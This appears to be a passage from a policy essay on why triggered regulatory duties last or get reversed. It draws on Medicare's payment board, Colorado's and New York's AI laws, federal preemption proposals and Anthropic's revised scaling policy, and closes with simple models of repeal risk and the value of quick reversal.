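No president ever nominated a member to Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board. Congress took back part of its funding, and opponents called it a rationing board even though the law barred it from proposing rationing. Medicare spending grew slowly enough that the actuary never found the trigger met, and in 2017 the program's trustees forecast that this would first happen in 2021. Congress repealed the board in February 2018 as part of a large budget law that passed the House 240–186. The vote was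 21 short of the three-fifths that the board's founding law required for repeal, but Congress could override that requirement with an ordinary statute.

The board had a clear trigger, a neutral decision-maker and a strong default, but it was abolished before it saved any money. It would have benefited taxpayers and patients in general, few of whom had heard of it, while the doctors and companies that expected lower payments knew what they stood to lose.

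### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 to prevent discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law did not cover catastrophic risk, but its main duties were set to trigger on a fixed date, February 1, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it while calling for changes to its "complex compliance regime" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

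Attempts to rewrite and then delay Colorado's AI law both failed in the regular session of 2025. Governor Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that August, which drew four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. Legislators, consumer groups and some technology companies reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it collapsed the next day, mainly over who would be liable when AI discriminated.

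The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, then changed his bill so that it only postponed the act to June 30, 2026. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reports that a fellow sponsor, Brianna Titone, took her name off the bill in protest at "kicking the can down the road". Business Law Today did not consider the delay a victory for the technology industry, because the act remained law. In hindsight, the delay was probably the decisive win. It gave opponents another full session to change the law, and companies that had put off complying ended up saving money.

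In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI bias law, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement, and a federal magistrate judge ordered him not to penalize or investigate violations until two weeks after the court rules on the injunction xAI plans to request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The order also covered any replacement law passed that session.

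The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that senators introduced the replacement bill on May 1, the Senate passed it 34–1, the House passed it 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision, explain bad outcomes, and let people correct their data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the original act will never take effect.

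The new duties start on January 1, 2027, but may not be enforceable then. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October. Colorado therefore used three of the six routes within nine months: postponement, non-enforcement and repeal. But the law had unusually many opponents because it would have bound banks, employers and schools as well as AI companies. A frontier AI law binds only a few developers, which are richer but have fewer natural allies.

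### What New York removed

New York's RAISE Act changed even faster. The version passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of event. This was a binding if-then rule, which no other state frontier law has. Governor Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and 98 days later signed a replacement that omitted the ban.

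Hochul could do this through chapter amendments, a New York custom in which a governor agrees to sign a bill on condition that the legislature soon changes it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that Hochul has used them more than any predecessor. They give a bill's opponents a second chance to influence it after the public vote, in private talks with the governor's office.

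| | As passed in June 2025 | After March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Who counts as large | Companies above set levels of spending on computation | Companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered above a set cost | Not covered as such |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
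| Regulator's power to write rules | None comparable | Broad |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists an annual audit and a whistleblower section among the provisions lost, but both belonged to an earlier draft. Legislators had removed the audit before the final vote, and the text they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, has no section on employees.

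Some of the changes strengthened the law by adding a regulator with cybersecurity experience and a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents, and by lowering the casualty threshold. But the law lost the ban, the only clause that could have stopped a release. Hochul's complaint about specificity could be made against the ban, since the bill left the developer, and later a court, to decide what was "unreasonable". A ban tied to a named test result would have been harder to attack as vague, but it might still have failed because the main argument for the rewrite was consistency with California, which had no ban.

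### Preemption of state triggers

Congress could displace all three state frontier laws at once. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, set rules for their own AI purchases, and regulate businesses that use AI.

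If the bill passed in 2027, Illinois's audits would probably never begin, because the bill's own audits and verifiers would replace them. The public might well be better protected as a result. But if a state later saw a new danger, it could not add an audit or reporting trigger of its own, and any new one would require Congress to act.

Preemption could also leave a gap if the Under Secretary raised the bill's thresholds. A developer that fell below the new thresholds would lose its federal duties, but the summary describes the ban on state duties by subject, not by which developers are covered. On that reading, neither the federal government nor a state could require that developer to report an incident. The Under Secretary is supposed to set thresholds that cover developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk. This limits the danger, but the same official judges which developers pose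 that risk.

In late 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the frontier laws of New York and California could be prime targets. An executive order cannot by itself preempt a state law, but a lawsuit can stop enforcement long before a judge decides the case, as happened in Colorado.

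### Anthropic's pause commitment

Companies have the same problem committing to their own rules. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first detailed if-then commitments. The company promised to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, which could have meant pausing. Anthropic removed that unilateral promise in the policy's third version, dated February 24, 2026.

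Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective-action argument for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It added that nobody could yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough.

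Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological weapons, the two are close, and Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard. They differ for models that could automate AI research, where the industry standard would require a strong argument that even top-tier states could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, extensive logging of its own AI development, and reports that outsiders will review. It also keeps some commitments that apply if it can be confident its competitors are doing the same.

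ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the three leading companies have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. State law would not have helped much, since it lets companies rewrite their own frameworks. Anthropic also keeps its statutory frameworks in documents separate from this policy.

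Anthropic's argument is serious, but the company had competitors in 2023 too and could have foreseen the disadvantage of pausing alone. That disadvantage has since become more immediate. Anthropic concludes, and its critics mostly agree, that its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. A law covering every American developer would remove much of the reason for abandoning the promise, but not all of it, because a legislature under pressure could make the same argument about developers abroad.

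### What makes a duty last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik found that ambitious reforms tend to survive after enactment when they break up the institutions that supported the old policy and lead people to invest in the new one. He also found that good design and a large majority at passage are not enough to make a reform last.

Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, so airlines that wanted protection had nowhere to ask for it. Surviving carriers rebuilt their networks, new ones entered, and passengers got used to cheaper tickets. A 1996 law was meant to replace farmers' price-linked subsidies with fixed payments that would decline over seven years, but it left in place the farm lobby and the congressional committees that dealt with it. When crop prices fell in 1998, Congress began making emergency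 payments, and in 2002 it restored price-linked support. Patashnik's cases are few, and it is easier to explain survival afterward than to predict it, but the Medicare board and Colorado's act both fit his account, since neither lasted long enough for anyone to invest in it.

An AI law could create its own supporters. Auditors and evaluators would earn money from it, insurers might use the reports it requires to set prices, and a developer that already had strong safeguards might want its rivals to pay for them too. These groups will also defend duties that are no longer useful, but that may be worth accepting for at least the first few years, when developers would otherwise be the only organized interest involved.

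Companies also have less to gain from repeal once they have spent money on compliance. Suppose a duty requires a developer to build a monitoring system for $30 million and then spend $5 million a year running it. Over five years, repeal saves the company $55 million if it comes before the system is built, but only $25 million if it comes just after. Postponing the duty lets companies put off building, which keeps the savings from repeal high. A company that has seen Colorado or the European Union move a date at the last moment has good reason to wait. A legislature could first require the parts that companies have to build, such as logging and secure storage, and leave the recurring paperwork until later.

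Whether a triggered duty survives probably depends as much on how many companies it hits at once as on who benefits. The Medicare formula cut the pay of every doctor in the program on the same day, which united them against it. The capital rules for banks, which have lasted since 1991, restrict only the banks that are in trouble at any given time. Healthy banks pay into the insurance fund that covers failures, so they have a reason to want weak rivals dealt with early. A capability trigger that applied to one developer's model would leave its competitors with little reason to help it resist, whereas one tied to the whole industry's progress would give all developers a reason to fight it together. This protection against repeal is weaker in AI than in banking, because each leading developer can expect its own next model to be caught.

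Having a duty take effect unless legislators vote to stop it helps less than advocates of that default hope. Both Medicare mechanisms worked this way, and opponents won 17 votes against one and needed to win only one against the other. The default helps most when the duty is too modest to be worth a major effort to defeat. Congress accepted the 5% cut of 2002 but did not accept any later cut for long. A postponed AI duty should therefore resume at the level it would have reached without the delay, and companies should not have to make up what they missed. If three years of postponed audits came due together, legislators would probably postpone them again.

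Passing similar laws in several states reduces the risk that one legislature will undo everything. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois law as part of a push for a national framework led by states. Suppose each state has a 20% chance of repealing its law, independently of the others, and Congress has a 15% chance of preempting them all. With one state, the chance of ending up with no law is

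0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 32%

With three it is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2³ ≈ 16%

Adding a fourth or fifth state would barely reduce the remaining risk, because almost all of it comes from Congress. States can also lead one another to strengthen or weaken their laws. New York, for example, dropped its ban on dangerous releases partly to match California.

Supporters of state laws therefore have more to gain from shaping the terms of preemption than from passing a law in another state. ARI would allow preemption only narrowly, and only alongside a strong federal framework. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. Both conditions apply when Congress passes the law, but federal duties can weaken afterward. A firmer clause would suspend a state law only for developers with equivalent federal duties, and only while those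 duties are in force.

The clause would need tests that a judge could apply quickly, such as whether federal standards have been issued, whether licensed verifiers exist and whether the required reports are being published. A test of "adequate enforcement" would be too vague. States would also have to be free to update their suspended laws, or obsolete statutes would come back into force. A later Congress could repeal the clause, but it would have to vote to do so and could no longer end oversight just by cutting a budget.

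### When reversal is the right answer

Some triggers should be repealed, delayed or overridden. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new Colorado law as an improvement that shifts attention from the technology to its effects on people. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time". If a legislature could not revise a bad trigger, the state would have to enforce it for years, and legislators who knew that would be reluctant to pass any trigger.

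The Medicare formula complicates this defense. Because overriding it was easy, Congress did so for twelve years and kept a formula that almost everyone considered broken. The temporary relief removed the pressure to find a permanent fix. In Colorado, legislators replaced a law that had never been applied, so they had forecasts of its costs but no evidence about whether it worked. The public can learn more about a trigger from a reversal when the duty has been in force for a while and someone has measured the results.

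How much ease of reversal is desirable depends on how good the evidence of danger is. The earlier example with invented numbers put the cost of needlessly licensing a safe model at 10 and the cost of failing to act against a dangerous one at 20. Suppose that quick reversal cuts the first cost to 2.5, because mistaken licensing ends sooner. It also means that political pressure lifts some correct decisions, a share r of them, and the public then bears the full cost of the danger. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, quick reversal is worth having when

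(1 − p) × 7.5 > p × r × 20

A model flagged by one test has about a 32% chance of being dangerous, and quick reversal is worthwhile unless it lifts the duty from roughly 80% or more of the dangerous models. For a model flagged by two independent tests, the chance is about 81%, and quick reversal is worthwhile only if it lifts the duty from fewer than about 9% of the dangerous models. A statute could therefore let an agency lift a duty within days if it rests on a single test, but require new evidence and a published explanation first if it rests on two.
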